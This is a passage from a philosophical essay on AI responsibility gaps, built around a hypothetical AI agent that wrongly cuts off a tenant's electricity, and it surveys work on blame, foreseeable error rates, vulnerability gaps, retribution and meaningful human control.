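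6. Therefore nobody is culpable for it.

Premises 2 to 5 are enough for the conclusion if machines, individuals and groups are the only candidates for responsibility. Premise 1 makes the conclusion troubling, because without it the injury could simply be bad luck.

Premise 2 is safe to assume for present systems. Premise 3 is widely accepted. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) list three conditions for blame: the person must be a moral agent, must have had causal control, and must have known, or should have known, that the act was wrong or its consequences unacceptable. They report wide agreement that all three conditions are necessary, but much disagreement about what each requires.

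Some philosophers would still reject premise 3, drawing on Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. On Strawson's view, practices of resentment, gratitude and blame are what make people responsible. The six-line argument relies on the rival view, that responsibility depends on capacities such as control and people's reactions are at best a good guide to it. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, sorted writers on AI by this distinction and found nobody who both sided with Strawson and believed in responsibility gaps. This is to be expected, because if a fitting practice of resenting the letting company could make the company responsible, its lack of control over the closure would not automatically excuse it.

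### What the software firm could foresee

Premise 4 is open to doubt. Nobody knew that the agent would close this account on this night, but companies that use AI agents at scale know a good deal about the errors these agents make in general.

Suppose the software firm has sold its agent to many letting companies and the copies together make 2,000,000 decisions a year. One decision in 500,000 causes grave harm, so the firm should expect four grave harms a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/500,000)^2,000,000, or about 98%. Suppose also that human clerks doing the same work would cause grave harm once in 100,000 decisions, or twenty times a year.

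What a person or company can foresee depends on how many of these decisions concern them. The letting company in the example, which has 4,000 flats, accounts for one decision in a hundred.

| | Decisions a year | Grave harms expected from the agent | Chance of at least one | Grave harms expected from clerks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 2,000,000 | 4 | 98% | 20 | Over 99.9% |
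| Letting company | 20,000 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.2 | 18% |
| One flat | 5 | 0.00001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00005 | 1 in 20,000 |

The software firm can be nearly certain that its product will badly hurt somebody this year. The letting company should expect such a harm about once in 25 years, and neither company can predict which tenant it will be.

Matthias dismissed error rates in a footnote, arguing that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help assign responsibility. But foreseeing a risk is enough to make someone culpable. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, and on any one trip he will probably get home without hitting anyone, but he is still culpable if he kills a pedestrian. The software firm foresees its risk much more exactly than the driver does.

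So premise 4 fails as far as the firm's knowledge is concerned, and the firm cannot excuse itself by saying that it didn't know which tenant would suffer. It can still say that it had good reason to take the risk. That would be a justification, which shows that an act was not wrong, whereas an excuse, such as innocent ignorance, removes blame for a wrong act. The figures that weaken the firm's excuse also give it a justification, because clerks would have injured twenty people instead of four.

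The justification depends on the figures. If clerks caused grave harm only once in 2,000,000 decisions, they would injure one tenant a year, and a firm that replaced them to save money would be knowingly accepting three more injuries a year. An agent that is safer on average can also be more dangerous for some tenants. At five decisions per flat each year, the agent handles 400,000 flats. Suppose 4,000 of them have a tenant who relies on a medical device, and all four of the agent's grave errors fall on those flats because it tends to overlook notes about devices. If the clerks' twenty errors would be spread evenly across all the flats, a tenant with a device faces a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from the agent, against 1 in 20,000 from clerks. The agent is then twenty times more dangerous than clerks for this tenant, even though it is five times safer on average. A firm that measured only the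 average should have looked further, and the tenant could blame it for that.

Ignorance can also become an excuse again if errors come in batches. Suppose every misreading affects twenty flats on the same night. The expected number of harms is still four a year, but the chance of any harm in a given year drops to about 18%. A firm could run the agent for several years without an injury and honestly believe it was much safer than it really was.

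Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would add that an agent may do better than clerks and still be too dangerous. People forgive some failings as part of being human, and may reasonably hold machines to a higher standard.

### Control over a risk

Johannes Himmelreich objects to the other half of premise 4. Suppose a killer has two captives and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer did not control which captive died but is plainly responsible for the death, because starting the machine ensured that one of them would die. Himmelreich argues that, similarly, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon does not control which targets it bombs, but does control whether anyone faces the risk of being bombed, and can be responsible for taking that risk.

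The letting company had the same sort of control. It decided whether to give a system that sometimes closes the wrong account the power to close accounts, though it could not control this closure. If all the letting companies that use the agent decided together, they would control how many people get hurt and, to some extent, which people, but not whether anyone gets hurt, because somebody almost certainly would with clerks too.

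This objection doesn't show that anyone is to blame in the tenant's case, and Himmelreich doesn't claim that it does. In another of his examples, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The head of the team has to answer for taking the risk, but whether the head is also to blame depends on the evidence available, the duties of the job and whether the decision was reckless. The letting company's lawyers could accept all of this and argue that the company did control the risk and managed it well.

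### An accident, or an earlier fault

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that responsibility gaps do not exist. They define a gap as a case where an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, yet no human can be blamed for it. They think anyone who claims to have found such a case has probably overlooked one of two possibilities.

One possibility is that the harm was an accident for which blame is not appropriate. For example, a sober driver might crash because the sun is in her eyes, though she was neither negligent nor reckless. If the risk she imposed on others was acceptable, she is not to blame, however terrible the crash.

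Somebody may also carry indirect blame for an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly by the time he crashes, but he could have decided not to drive. The person who made the earlier choice need not be the one who directly causes the harm. If you sabotage someone else's car, you may well be indirectly responsible for the crash that follows. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply this to "enablers", the people who design, make and regulate an artificial agent without operating it. If a self-driving car hits someone, nobody was driving it, but its engineers may have been negligent months earlier.

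In the electricity case, somebody decided that the agent could close an account without first writing to the tenant, and somebody decided how doubtful a closure had to be before the property manager saw it. If either decision was careless, whoever made it is indirectly to blame. If everyone took due care, the injury was an accident, so there is no responsibility gap in either case. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use similar reasoning against the fear that companies will use machines to escape blame. They argue that people who set up a machine for that purpose are to blame for doing so.

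I think the dilemma settles most real cases. Few companies could defend every choice they made before an accident, and following industry practice is a weak defence. If the software firm expects four serious injuries a year and could prevent three of them by sending a letter a week before each closure, it ought to do so.

The dilemma works less well when the earlier fault is tiny. Suppose the employee who decided which closures to refer was slightly careless. That employee is indirectly to blame, so there is no gap as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define it, but slight carelessness seems out of proportion to a permanent injury. They acknowledge in a footnote that a definition could allow for degrees, with a gap wherever the available blame falls short of the severity of the event. There would be many gaps by that standard, but they would not be peculiar to AI, because a clerk who overlooks a note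 at the end of a long shift may be only slightly careless too.

### Whether blame is fitting

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So if blame is fitting, there must be someone to blame, and premise 1 is inconsistent with the conclusion that nobody is culpable.

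This is a good argument against the idea that the tenant's injury produced a quantity of blame that now has no owner, but it does not show that nothing is missing. If a swimmer is drowning off a beach with nobody close enough to help, then nobody has a reason to attempt a rescue, by the principle that reasons require possibility. The swimmer still needs to be rescued, and the beach still lacks a lifeguard. The tenant may likewise lack someone to blame even if nobody has a reason to blame anyone.

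Himmelreich's test expresses this better than premise 1. It requires only that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible, not that blame is fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that this comparison is an "anthropomorphic mistake". A machine that isn't a moral agent resembles a young child more than an adult, and when a toddler breaks something, nobody thinks blame is missing.

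The comparison with an adult does need a defence. An adult is a better comparison than a toddler because clerks used to close accounts, and a tenant injured by a careless clerk had someone to blame. Comparing the software with a clerk shows what changed for tenants when software took over, without assuming that the software is like a person. This defence requires a weaker premise 1, that blame would have been fitting if a clerk had closed the account with the note on the screen. That is true, and it is enough to distinguish the tenant's injury from one caused by a storm.

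### Companies and many hands

The letting company may be a moral agent in its own right, as List thinks companies can be. That gives the tenant another candidate for blame. But a company, like a person, is culpable only if it did something wrong, and this one checked the trial results and arranged for a person to review doubtful closures.

According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, the philosopher David Copp describes a corporate wrong for which every member has an excuse or a justification, finds it implausible that nobody is to blame, and concludes that the organisation itself must be a moral agent. They reply that an organisation unable to respond to moral reasons would be exempt from blame, however strongly anyone felt that blame was due. They also note that Copp's reasoning might apply equally to machines. If it did, the electricity agent would become a moral agent whenever everyone behind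 it was innocent, which is hard to believe.

Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* (2025) that AI has not created a new kind of gap. Looking for responsible individuals leads to the familiar problem of many hands, and giving up on individuals means accepting that collectives can be responsible. Most real accidents probably involve many hands. Suppose the developer mentions deep in its documentation that the model sometimes overlooks attached notes. The software firm tests the agent on accounts that have few notes. The letting company sets it to refer slightly too few closures, and the property manager never asks what it isn't referring. Each lapse is trivial, but together they cut off the tenant's power, much as a series of lapses sank the ferry at Zeebrugge.

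In that version, premise 5 might be false. An organisation can have a fault that none of its members has, such as failing to make it anyone's job to compare the documentation with the tests. But the lapses here occurred in separate organisations, which together are not a single agent in any ordinary sense. The reduction to many hands explains how small faults can produce a large harm, so it doesn't apply to the original version, in which nobody lapsed.

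### Responsibility for the gap itself

When nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may still be responsible for that fact. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, make this idea precise. In their model, *n* agents act one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones chose, and a rule γ determines which combinations of choices are acceptable. An agent is responsible, in the basic sense, if the rule was broken and the agent had an option that would have guaranteed compliance whatever the later agents did. Writing *v*ᵢ for the choices open to agent *i*, and reading ∃ as "there is a choice" and ∀ as "for every choice", the definition is:

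$$R_i = \neg\gamma \wedge \exists v_i \forall v_{i+1} \cdots \forall v_n\, \gamma$$

The responsibility gap *G* contains every outcome in which the rule was broken and no agent is responsible in this sense:

$$G = \neg\gamma \wedge \neg R_1 \wedge \cdots \wedge \neg R_n$$

An agent has second-order responsibility if the outcome falls in the gap and the agent had an option that would have guaranteed staying out of it:

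$$R_i^2 = G \wedge \exists v_i \forall v_{i+1} \cdots \forall v_n\, \neg G$$

Third-order responsibility is responsibility for an outcome in which nobody has responsibility of either lower order, and so on upwards.

Jiang and Naumov illustrate the definitions with two factories on a river. Each has 20 kg of a pollutant, 15 kg is enough to kill the fish, and factory A decides before factory B. Suppose A dumps its pollutant and the fish die. B could not have saved them, and A could not have guaranteed their survival because B might have dumped its pollutant anyway, so neither is responsible in the basic sense. But A has second-order responsibility, because if it had held back, B would have been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov prove that if each of *n* agents acts once and it is possible to satisfy the rule, then whenever the rule is broken some agent has responsibility of order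 *n* or lower. They also show that checking whether responsibility up to a given order is enough to close the gap gets computationally harder as the order rises.

The theorem doesn't refute the six-line argument, because its definitions don't require a responsible agent to be a moral agent. The electricity agent acted last and could have left the account open, so under these definitions the software is responsible and there is no responsibility gap.

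A small change makes the model more useful here. Suppose that machines never count as responsible, that the letting company chooses between a clerk and the AI agent, and that whichever it chooses then handles the tenant's file. The company cannot guarantee that the account stays open, because a clerk might also close it by mistake, so the company is not responsible in the basic sense. If a clerk makes the mistake, the clerk is responsible. If the AI agent makes it, nobody is, and that outcome is the gap. The company could have avoided the gap by choosing a clerk, so it has second-order responsibility. (If it could simply have left every account open, it would be responsible in the basic sense instead.)

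This result shows who could have prevented the gap, which the six-line argument does not. It does not make the company culpable, because the definitions cover only what an agent could have guaranteed, not what it knew or whether its choice was justified. The letting company would reply that it avoided clerks because clerks would have injured five times as many people.

### What "structural" has to mean

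Hlynskyi calls the deficit of responsibility structural, which has to mean more than that AI accidents are complicated, or a good investigation would close the deficit. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes two replacements: the "epistemic responsibility gap", which is the difficulty of identifying who is to blame, and "control misalignment", which is a fault in how control is distributed. A structural deficit has to be more than an epistemic gap, because it must remain even if the tenant has the agent's complete log and every email that anyone sent about it. Oimann and Tollon similarly hold that making AI systems transparent and tracing every cause is not enough to solve the problem, because it also concerns whether anyone is responsible at all.

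The deficit in responsibility must also remain when everyone has done their duty. If better conduct would have removed it, the cause was negligence, perhaps by many people.

A crash in low sun can pass both of these tests, but nobody would call it structural. Sparrow distinguishes accidents without a culprit, which happen in every war, from the use of weapons for which it may typically be impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they cause. A structural deficit must likewise come from the way people have arranged the work, so that anyone who understands the arrangement can expect more cases. A person who could be responsible must also have been able to do the work instead, since otherwise deficits left by storms would be structural too.

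A deficit of responsibility is structural when two conditions hold. The first is that people give a job to something that cannot be responsible for doing it badly, although they could have given it to a person who could be responsible for it. The second is that this will predictably lead to harms for which nobody is culpable, even if all the facts are known and everyone involved has done their duty.

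The electricity case meets this definition. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could agree and still deny that there is a responsibility gap, because a case can meet the definition without blame being fitting. The definition also leaves open how much the deficit matters. In the example, the arrangement with the deficit injures four people a year, while the one without it injures twenty.

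## What is lost when nobody can be blamed

The software firm could accept that its agent leaves a deficit of responsibility and still argue that this doesn't matter, since clerks would injure five times as many tenants. An insurer can compensate the people the agent does injure, and engineers can look for the fault and correct it. If blame would add nothing to that, the firm might as well keep using the agent.

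*Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) describes in detail what blame adds. It examines how blame affects the person who receives it, which Matthias and Sparrow mostly did not address.

### How blame changes people

Matthias and Sparrow traced the problem to a lack of knowledge and control. Vallor and Vierkant reply that people often lack both. Stereotypes, hunger, tiredness and cues in the surroundings affect people's decisions without their noticing. In one experiment they cite, subliminal glimpses of a national flag led people to vote for more centrist parties. People also often make up reasons for their own behaviour and sincerely believe them. Psychologists dispute how well such findings replicate, but everyday examples are common. A clerk who closed the tenant's account might not know why she ignored the note, and the tenant would still hold her responsible. Vallor and Vierkant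 therefore argue that a lack of knowledge and control does not explain what is special about AI.

That slightly overstates the point. The clerk could have reread the file, whereas nothing prompted anyone at the letting company to open it. But imperfect control can't be enough to remove responsibility, because then hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

To explain how people can fairly blame one another if they know and control so little, Vallor and Vierkant draw on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who justify blame by what it does for people over time. On this "agency cultivation" view, being responsible is a skill. Vallor and Vierkant compare it to being a competent mountain biker, which takes constant practice, unlike being lactose intolerant. People keep up the skill by living among others who react to them. The indignation of someone you have hurt, and your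 own shame, make you notice what you missed. Blame can therefore be fair even if you lacked full control at the time, as long as you are able to improve.

Gogoshin supports blaming machines, but Vallor and Vierkant argue that this view doesn't justify doing so, even though machines can improve too. They say the purpose of blame is to develop agents who understand moral reasons, which takes more than better behaviour. They cite the philosopher Per-Erik Milam's remark that nobody would call an asteroid a responsible agent just because engineers could steer it away from Earth.

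### Two wrong diagnoses

Blame can work in this way only on someone it can hurt. Vallor and Vierkant call this "vulnerability" and think a healthy exchange needs it on both sides. A doctor can injure a patient, and the patient's anger can damage the doctor's confidence, reputation and professional standing. The patient therefore also owes the doctor something, such as a fair hearing.

They compare two cases in which a wrong diagnosis leaves a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a clinician makes the diagnosis and gives it to the patient in person. Even in hindsight she can't say why she read the symptoms as she did, and she may be blameless, but both know that she has to answer for it. Seeing that the patient feels betrayed may make the clinician more careful, or quicker to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

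In the second case, the patient uploads some test results and an autonomous system returns the diagnosis. A medical professional occasionally checks samples of the system's output but never meets patients. She works in a team with software engineers and data scientists, who are equally remote from this patient. It's unclear why she, or any of the others, should be the one to face the patient's anger. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap, meaning that nobody both has a relationship of trust with the injured person and is open to being hurt by that person's response.

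They then suppose that the medical professional in the second case invented the system, built it and runs it alone. She understands the error no better than the team did, but she is clearly responsible for it. The machine is the same in both versions, so the gap must come from how the work is divided. If the tenant's landlady had written the electricity software herself and used it for her own four flats, the tenant would know who to blame.

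The tenant does know the property manager, but that may not help much. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk worker facing passengers stranded by an automated system. She didn't cause the problem, can't see why it happened and can't fix it, and the passengers know that shouting at her would be unfair. She can be hurt, but nobody learns anything from it, and Vallor and Vierkant count her position as a moral injury in itself. The property manager, who reviewed every closure the agent referred, is in much the same position.

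All this fits the claim in *Uncovering the gap* that the problem is one of many hands. Vallor and Vierkant accept that bureaucracies and corporations produced vulnerability gaps long before AI, but argue that AI makes these gaps worse by splitting up acts that one person used to perform. They think, for example, that artists who use image generators feel less shame about copying other people's work because the tool did the copying. They base this on what such artists write online, which is weak evidence for a claim about society as a whole.

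The vulnerability gap is different from the culpability gap, and either can occur without the other:

| | Somebody the victim can confront | Nobody the victim can confront |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody is culpable** | A careless clerk who has to face the tenant | A careless engineer at the model developer who never hears of the injury |
| **Nobody is culpable** | The clinician who made a blameless error | The electricity agent's closure of the account |

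Proving that some distant engineer was slightly careless would therefore close one gap but not the other. The distinction also explains why Oimann and Tollon found no writer who both agreed with Strawson that practices of blame come first and believed in responsibility gaps. Vallor and Vierkant look like an exception, but the gap they believe in is a breakdown in the practice itself.

### Lawsuits and lost custom

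Although a company feels no shame, it can lose money. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that companies using AI face legal and reputational risks even where the United States has rolled back federal regulation. If those risks make the software firm careful, it may not matter that nobody there feels the tenant's anger.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, gives a more general reason not to share critics' fear that people who escape responsibility will stop taking care. Nobody thinks that a machine's autonomy excuses someone who was careless or malicious, so a responsibility gap can arise only where people did take care. Blame, claims for damages and punishment therefore still deter carelessness. Königs admits that it can be hard to say how much care is enough when a technology is new, so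 people will sometimes blame the innocent and miss the guilty.

The money can be a strong incentive. If each grave injury costs the software firm £2 million, letters that prevent three of the four injuries each year are worth sending as long as they cost less than £6 million a year. The firm could see that without anyone feeling anything. Shame might work less well here, because the letting company should expect a grave injury only about once in 25 years, so most of its property managers would never have one to learn from. The software firm, by contrast, sees the errors of every copy of its agent. Aviation is also evidence against the idea that safety depends on blame. Under international rules, the purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame, and flying has become extremely safe.

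But the strength of financial pressure depends on who gets hurt. Vallor and Vierkant imagine an autonomous vehicle that drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam. They argue that fining the company without blaming anyone in particular would not satisfy the victims or restore trust. The manufacturer would probably also have had little to fear from these victims beforehand, since homeless people bring few lawsuits and buy few cars. Tenants are better placed, but they can't easily switch landlords when they dislike how their landlord's agent handles the electricity.

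Vallor and Vierkant also consider the philosopher Mandi Astola's proposal to cultivate good character in organisations. They reply that several organisations usually stand behind an autonomous system, and that even in a decent one, staff may be able to offer only a sincere apology. Finally, they argue that confronting one another not only makes people behave but also builds trust, solidarity and self-understanding. These would suffer without it, even if something else kept companies careful. The lawsuits objection doesn't answer this claim, but Vallor and Vierkant don't measure how much trust or solidarity is at stake.

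### The wish to punish someone

People who are injured often want to see somebody punished. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argued that robots will cause more and more harm without deserving punishment for it, so this desire will increasingly have no proper target. Danaher called this mismatch a retribution gap and thought it much harder to close than gaps in legal liability. Unlike compensation, which an insurer can pay even when nobody was at fault, deserved punishment can't be transferred to someone else.

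Danaher warned that when nobody can rightly be blamed, people might punish the wrong person, and manufacturers might encourage them to blame the robot. People might also lose trust in the law if their desire for punishment often went unmet.

Kneer and Christen tested part of this in an online survey based on Sparrow's story of the bombed soldiers. They recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. After excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or weren't native speakers, they had 103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans. In their scenario, a general had sent the aircraft to attack a metal factory. They randomly assigned participants to read that the pilot was either an experienced human or an AI system able to make its own decisions. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general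 were, first causally and then morally.

They thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but they divided moral responsibility differently. The table gives the size of each difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Difference in moral responsibility | United States | Japan | Germany |
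|---|---|---|---|
| AI pilot rated lower than human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General rated higher for sending the AI pilot than for sending the human | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The AI pilot's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany and did not differ significantly from it in Japan, although Sparrow had expected people to baulk at holding a machine morally responsible. The average for pilot and general together was much the same in both versions, so people seem to have shifted some responsibility from the pilot to the general.

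The survey supports Danaher's claim that people keep looking for someone to hold responsible. It doesn't directly test the desire for retribution, because it included no question about punishment. A sample of this size could also miss a small difference, so it doesn't prove that the totals were equal. The scenario was a deliberate war crime, and the results may not apply to something like a wrongly closed electricity account. Kneer and Christen want to see other scenarios and a wider range of countries studied.

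An American experiment is closer to the tenant's case. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Whether Jarvis was described as an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot made no significant difference to how wrong people thought the action was, but it made a large difference whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. People may therefore judge the electricity agent harshly, because it had the note about the medical device in its files.

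If these results carry over, the tenant's neighbours will find someone to blame. They may blame both the agent and the property manager, whose position resembles the general's. Yet the manager did everything right, and blaming the agent could shield a careless company in a later case. The immediate danger is therefore that people will blame the wrong party. There is much less evidence for Danaher's longer-term worry about trust in the law.

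### Whether the gap is worth worrying about

Königs does not think an unmet desire to blame is much of a problem. He argues that it would be odd to wish for more blameworthy people so that others could have someone to blame. He also doubts that retribution is ever justified, so he isn't inclined to cater to the desire for it.

That argument is persuasive about the desire for someone to blame. The tenant would hardly be better off if the property manager had ignored the note on purpose. But the tenant might reasonably want something else a culprit would have provided, such as someone obliged to listen.

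Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about respect. He argued that we treat enemy soldiers like vermin if nobody can be responsible for killing them. Königs replies that there are many other ways to show respect. A government could build monuments to the people its weapons killed, or commanders could observe a minute's silence. Königs argues that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might require autonomous weapons if these make fewer mistakes. Königs applies the same reasoning to civilian machines, and the software firm could likewise argue that it respects tenants by using a system that injures four of them instead of twenty.

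The sixteen people who escape injury have good reason to agree. The comparison with monuments is less convincing for the tenant. Nobody has to reply to a monument, but the tenant is alive and may want to dispute the company's account of what happened. Vallor and Vierkant's clinician has to hear the patient out, and a gesture of respect can't replace that.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that Königs's position makes no sense, because a responsibility gap that troubles nobody is like a calamity that bothers no one. That may be right about what the words mean, but it doesn't show that the tenant has lost anything. Königs had already addressed definitions that treat a gap as problematic by nature. If everyone adopted one, he would say that there are no responsibility gaps.

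### People who escape blame

Some writers go further than Königs and argue that a responsibility gap can be a good thing. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) bases this argument on tragic choices, where two obligations conflict and failing to meet either one is a real wrong. For example, a doctor in the pandemic might have had two patients who needed a ventilator and only one to give. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no conflict, by handing the decision to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt.

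Delegating a painful choice usually moves the burden to another person. Danaher mentions Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. A machine could make the choice without suffering for it, but this relieves people of the burden only if nobody then traces responsibility back to those who used the machine.

Danaher grants that people who delegate a tragic choice to a machine can still be responsible for delegating it, but he holds that doing so may be entirely justified even though every option involves some wrong. He concedes that companies could use this argument as an excuse, and suggests deliberating openly before delegating any such choice and creating a social insurance fund for people harmed by it. He limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the habit of making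 moral decisions.

The tenant's case falls outside those limits. Closing the account wasn't a tragic choice, because leaving it open would have wronged nobody. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* discusses similar cases in medicine, where the outcome may be tragic but the choice is not, and recommends that people take responsibility for them. The electricity agent would face a tragic choice if, say, a shortage left enough power for only one of two flats with medical devices. A clerk who had to choose between those tenants might never get over the decision, and Danaher's argument would then have some force.

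Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue, without relying on tragic choices, that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. This gives us a reason to prefer a procedure that leaves nobody responsible, though other considerations may outweigh it. In their main example, a government can have either officials or an AI system decide who receives a benefit. Both make the same errors and wrongly turn away the same number of applicants. But if officials decide, some of them also become wrongdoers and face the guilt and sanctions that follow, which using the AI system would avoid.

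On one view, wrongdoing makes a life worse even without guilt or sanctions. Suppose you hear that your daughter and another girl are in hospital because one attacked the other. Like many parents, you would surely hope that your daughter wasn't the attacker, even if nobody could ever find out. But overlooking a note at work is much less serious, and a parent would probably mind it less.

One objection is that if doing wrong makes a life worse, doing right should make it better, and automation takes away both. Mainz and colleagues answer with a simple model in which a right decision is worth +10 to the person who makes it and a wrong one −10. For officials who are right only four times in ten, the average value of a decision is

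$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times (-10) = -2$$

With the AI system it is zero, because nobody is responsible either way, so the AI system comes out ahead. But the clerks in the electricity example cause grave harm only once in 100,000 decisions. Counting every other decision as right, their average is

$$0.99999 \times 10 + 0.00001 \times (-10) = 9.9998$$

On these weights, automation takes far more from the clerks than it spares them. It benefits them only if one grave wrong counts for more than 99,999 routine right decisions. It could, since paying a bill correctly adds almost nothing to anyone's life, and Mainz and colleagues think that wrongs can weigh more than rights. But the argument is strongest for bad decision-makers, and there are better reasons to replace them.

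In any case, the benefit goes to the clerk who would otherwise have closed the account. The tenant gets nothing from it.

### The tenant's loss and society's

An insurer can compensate the tenant, and the agent's records may provide an explanation. But the tenant still lacks a person who has to listen, who can't dismiss what the tenant says, and who may act differently afterwards. A culprit would often fill that role, though not one who had moved abroad, and a blameless clinician could fill it too.

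This loss is real but probably not large enough to justify going back to clerks. Few tenants choosing in advance would accept five times the risk of grave harm to have someone to blame if it happened. Tenants whom the agent put at greater risk would have reason to prefer clerks, but that reason would be their safety rather than having someone to blame.

Society faces different losses. Companies may learn too little from their mistakes, though liability and good records can do much to prevent that. The risk that innocent employees will take the blame is harder to remove, because people tend to look for someone to blame after a harm. Vallor and Vierkant also worry that people will get out of practice at answering to one another, an effect that would show only over many cases and many years, if at all.

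A response that helps the tenant may do nothing for the public, and vice versa. If the letting company sacked the property manager, the tenant might feel some satisfaction, but everyone else would see an innocent person lose a job. If engineers corrected the fault next week and grave injuries fell from four a year to one, the public would have most of what it could want from the case, but the tenant would still be looking for someone to talk to.

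## Technical safeguards and human oversight

Reducing harm and making someone responsible for the harm that remains are separate aims, though people who promise human oversight of AI often seem to promise both. A warning letter before each closure would prevent some injuries but make no one responsible for the rest. Requiring the property manager to sign every closure, even without reading it, would name someone responsible for each injury but wouldn't prevent any.

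Hlynskyi claims that technical safeguards do not remove the deficit of responsibility. This is plainly true of letters and better software, which nobody designed for that purpose. It is less clear for human oversight, which brings back a person who can bear responsibility.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who deny that responsibility gaps exist, think the real problem with AI systems is too little control. An agent has causal control over an outcome if its action brings it about. It has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. The electricity agent had causal control over the tenant's power supply but no moral control. It can still emulate moral control by treating the note about a medical device as a considerate clerk would. A control gap exists when an agent's causal control "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate".

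How much control an agent should have depends on the risk it poses. On this account, a control gap exists exactly when an agent exposes other people to a morally unacceptable risk. A drunk driver therefore has a control gap even if he gets home safely, and an AI agent can have one for years before anyone is hurt.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the people who design, make and regulate an AI system have a duty to close its control gaps. They call this a second-order duty, because it is a duty to put the system in a position to do what it ought to do. They describe four ways of fulfilling it:

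| Method | What it does | For the electricity agent |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | Gives the system moral control of its own | Nobody knows how to do this |
| Meaningful human control | Lets people correct the system in the light of moral reasons | Someone who understands the agent reviews closures and can stop them |
| Safety engineering | Adds barriers that prevent harm or limit it | The software blocks the closure of any account with a medical note, or restores the power at once if a device loses it |
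| Social control | Restricts where and how the system may work | A rule keeps AI agents away from the accounts of tenants with medical devices |

Moral agency and human control raise the level of control over an AI system. Barriers and restrictions make the system less dangerous, so it needs less control.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that there is no control gap once the risk is acceptable, because they count any remaining harm as an accident.

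This is a sensible way to decide whether a company may use an agent at all. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assume that an unacceptable risk is always somebody's fault. They write that if an artificial agent has a control gap, its makers or regulators must have failed in their duty and are in principle to blame. Suppose the electricity agent works perfectly except that on one night every four years, on average, it cuts off power to 100 tenants with medical devices and injures them all. That averages 25 injuries a year, more than the clerks' twenty. Yet if those nights come at random, a year-long trial across all 400,000 flats has about a 78% chance of passing without an injury. A firm that ran such a trial in good faith could be imposing an unacceptable risk without being at fault.

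Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that a careful firm would have limited how many accounts the agent could close in one night. That is good advice and probably deals with this fault, but it can't deal with every fault that nobody has imagined.

The acceptable-risk standard also settles only whether running the agent was right. The tenant could agree that the risk was worth taking and still want someone who is obliged to listen to them.

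### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the most developed proposal for keeping people responsible. The phrase became common in debates about autonomous weapons, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a philosophical theory in 2018. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) apply the theory to self-driving cars, aiming both to protect safety and to reduce responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, by contrast, adopt it only to close control gaps.

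The theory has two conditions. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in its design or use understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

A system tracks reasons if it would behave differently were those reasons different, even if no one is at the controls. In the electricity case, the reason was the tenant's dependence on a powered device, which everyone from the property manager to the software firm would have thought decisive. The agent failed to track that reason that night, because it had the note and closed the account anyway.

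But tracking comes in degrees, and an agent that makes one grave error in 500,000 decisions can still have a high degree of it. To judge the agent fairly, the firm would have to check how the agent handles similar notes, because the overall error rate can't show whether the agent made a rare mistake or tends to overlook such notes.

Tracing is harder to satisfy. The property manager knows that an angry tenant will come to the office, but sees only the closures the agent refers and has little idea what it does with the others. A researcher at the model developer may know that the model sometimes overlooks attached notes, but has never heard of the letting company. Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of knowledge. The best candidate is probably the software firm's head of product, who knows the error rates and chose which closures go to a human.

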